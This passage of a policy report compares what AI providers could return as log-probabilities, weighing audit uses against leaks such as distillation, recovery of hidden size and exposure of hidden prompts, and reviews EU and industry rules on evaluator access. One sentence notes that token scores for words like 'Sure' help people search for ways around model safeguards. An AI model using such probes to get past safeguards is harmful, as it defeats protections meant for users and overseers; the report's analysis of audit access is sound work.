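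These experiments don't directly measure what a competitor would gain from an API. The students without a teacher learned from web text. A competitor without log-probabilities would instead learn from the teacher's replies, which may already provide much of the benefit. The teacher also scored existing web text, which most APIs no longer do.

Imitators can already train models on text alone. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes fine-tuning smaller models on reasoning written by frontier models as a dominant low-cost method. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), distillation from text works with any model behind an API, although it loses the information in the probabilities. Withholding log-probabilities therefore slows imitation but doesn't stop it. Hiding the reasoning may protect more, because it removes text that a student model could learn from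 directly.

Competitors also have a harder time distilling a model if theirs uses a different vocabulary. *Towards Cross-Tokenizer Distillation* (2024) explains that the usual loss requires the teacher and student to share a vocabulary because it compares their probabilities token by token. If the student splits " sunny" into " sun" and "ny", it has no single token to compare with the teacher's probability of 0.62. The paper proposes a different loss that avoids this problem, so a different vocabulary is not a lasting defence.

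The number of positions a customer requests distinguishes auditors from imitators better than the length of the list at each position. Anshumann and colleagues trained their smaller student models on 10 billion tokens. A calibration test with 1,000 multiple-choice questions needs lists at 1,000 positions, and checking an endpoint every hour needs 8,760 a year. If a provider allowed each customer a million positions a year, collecting 10 billion in a year would take 10,000 accounts.

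Such a cap would be less effective against fine-tuning on a smaller set of replies. A set of 100,000 replies with 500 tokens each has 50 million positions, which 50 accounts could collect in a year. Identity checks would make that harder. OpenAI already requires a government ID before it supplies summaries of a model's reasoning, according to the O'Reilly article. The provider could also return lists only for the first token of the answer, which would be enough for most classification but nearly useless for imitating long replies.

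### The options compared

The table assumes that any logit bias leaves the returned values unchanged. The distillation percentages are from the 300-million-parameter students.

| What the provider returns | Audit tasks it supports | Leak it permits |
|---|---|---|
| No log-probabilities | comparing samples of text; agreement between repeated answers | distillation from text; slow recovery of probabilities if users can set a bias |
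| The sampled token only | average log-probability of a reply; probability of a passage the model writes itself | a rough hidden size, at very high cost |
| Top 5 | confidence on questions with few options; effects of prompt edits while both answers stay listed; tracking changes | usually the number format; about 44% of the distillation benefit |
| Top 20 | the same tasks with fewer missing answers; scores on a ten-level scale; some detectors of false statements | about 73% of the distillation benefit; some attributes of the input |
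| Rounded or noisy values | confidence in uncertain answers; large changes to an endpoint | probably most of the same distillation benefit, but not the number format |
| Scores for tokens the user names | exact log-odds between chosen answers; rare single tokens; judge scores on any scale | the full distribution, unless the provider limits the choice of tokens |
| Full distributions for vetted auditors | exact entropy and KL divergence; identity checks | hidden size, output layer and parts of hidden prompts, if an auditor misuses or loses the data |

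Rounding can remove information that honest users need. If a provider rounds log-probabilities to one decimal place, the probability of " sunny" changes only from 0.62 to 0.61, but every probability above about 0.951 becomes 1. A user can then no longer tell 0.96 from 0.9999, which would spoil rankings like the one based on the probability of YES. A student model would still learn that " sunny" was about three times as likely as " cloudy".

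Letting users request log-probabilities for tokens they name would solve the main problem with a short list, which is that the answer of interest may be missing. Without limits, it would also let them get the log-probability of every token. A user who could name any five tokens per request would need 20,000 requests to cover a vocabulary of 100,000, fewer than the logit-bias method needed.

A fixed menu would prevent this. If all users could name only the same 1,000 tokens, such as digits, letters and forms of "yes" and "no", their combined results could show at most 1,000 independent directions. For a model with a hidden size of 4,096, users would learn only that the hidden size was at least about 1,000. The menu would also contain too few ordinary words to help much with distillation. The provider could leave out words that help people search for ways around safeguards, such as "Sure",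 and reserve them for auditors. But users couldn't investigate a word nobody had thought to include.

Casper and colleagues describe three kinds of safeguard for use with vetted auditors. Auditors can run tests on the provider's servers through an API, without being able to copy the weights. They can work on site, as nuclear inspectors do. Contracts can require confidentiality and bar conflicts of interest, as in financial auditing.

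Letting auditors submit code for the provider to run could limit how much probability data leaves the company. An auditor who wanted the KL divergence between two versions of a model could submit code to compute it and receive a single number for each prompt. The auditor would have to trust that the provider ran the code on the right models.

### What evaluators can ask for

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Appendix 3.4 says that evaluation teams will have adequate access to the model, including, "as appropriate", its activations, gradients and "logits (or other forms of raw model outputs)", which include log-probabilities.

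Under the code's wording, a developer could argue that logits aren't appropriate for a particular evaluation. The code also doesn't specify how many tokens the access must cover at each position. Five logits per position would be less useful than five log-probabilities, because evaluators couldn't use them to calculate the total probability of the remaining tokens.

Appendix 3.5 extends this access to independent external evaluators, who must have relevant expertise, secure systems and an agreement to protect confidential information. A developer does not have to use them if its model is similar to one already judged safe, or if it searches early and finds nobody qualified. Developers may not store or analyse evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission, which should make it harder for them to learn what an audit looks like and prepare for it. They must also weigh the security risks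 of giving evaluators more access.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can comply with the law without following the code, and the Commission's enforcement powers, which include demanding access to models, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the code's chairs say they drafted its safety chapter for only about 5 to 15 providers. The chapter specifies four risks: weapons such as chemical and biological ones, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It would not entitle customers to logits if they suspected that an endpoint was serving a cheaper model.

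New York City's Local Law 144 requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools, but Cen and Alur point out that the rules don't specify what access the auditor has to the algorithm. The audits are based on measures such as each group's selection rate. Selection rates can miss a shift in probability that is too small to change the decision, like the one in the loan example.

Voluntary arrangements also shape what evaluators see. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, describes how member firms use outside assessments, "where appropriate", to confirm their own results and add expertise. Because the report describes practice, it gives evaluators no right to particular data.

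SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, helped write and has adopted the AEF-1 standard with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum. To meet the standard's access requirement, SecureBio tests versions as close as possible to the release version, with the same tools and reasoning settings. This makes the results more realistic but doesn't guarantee access to token probabilities. A test version that exactly matched GPT-6.2's public interface wouldn't return any, so an evaluator who needed them would have to request them separately.
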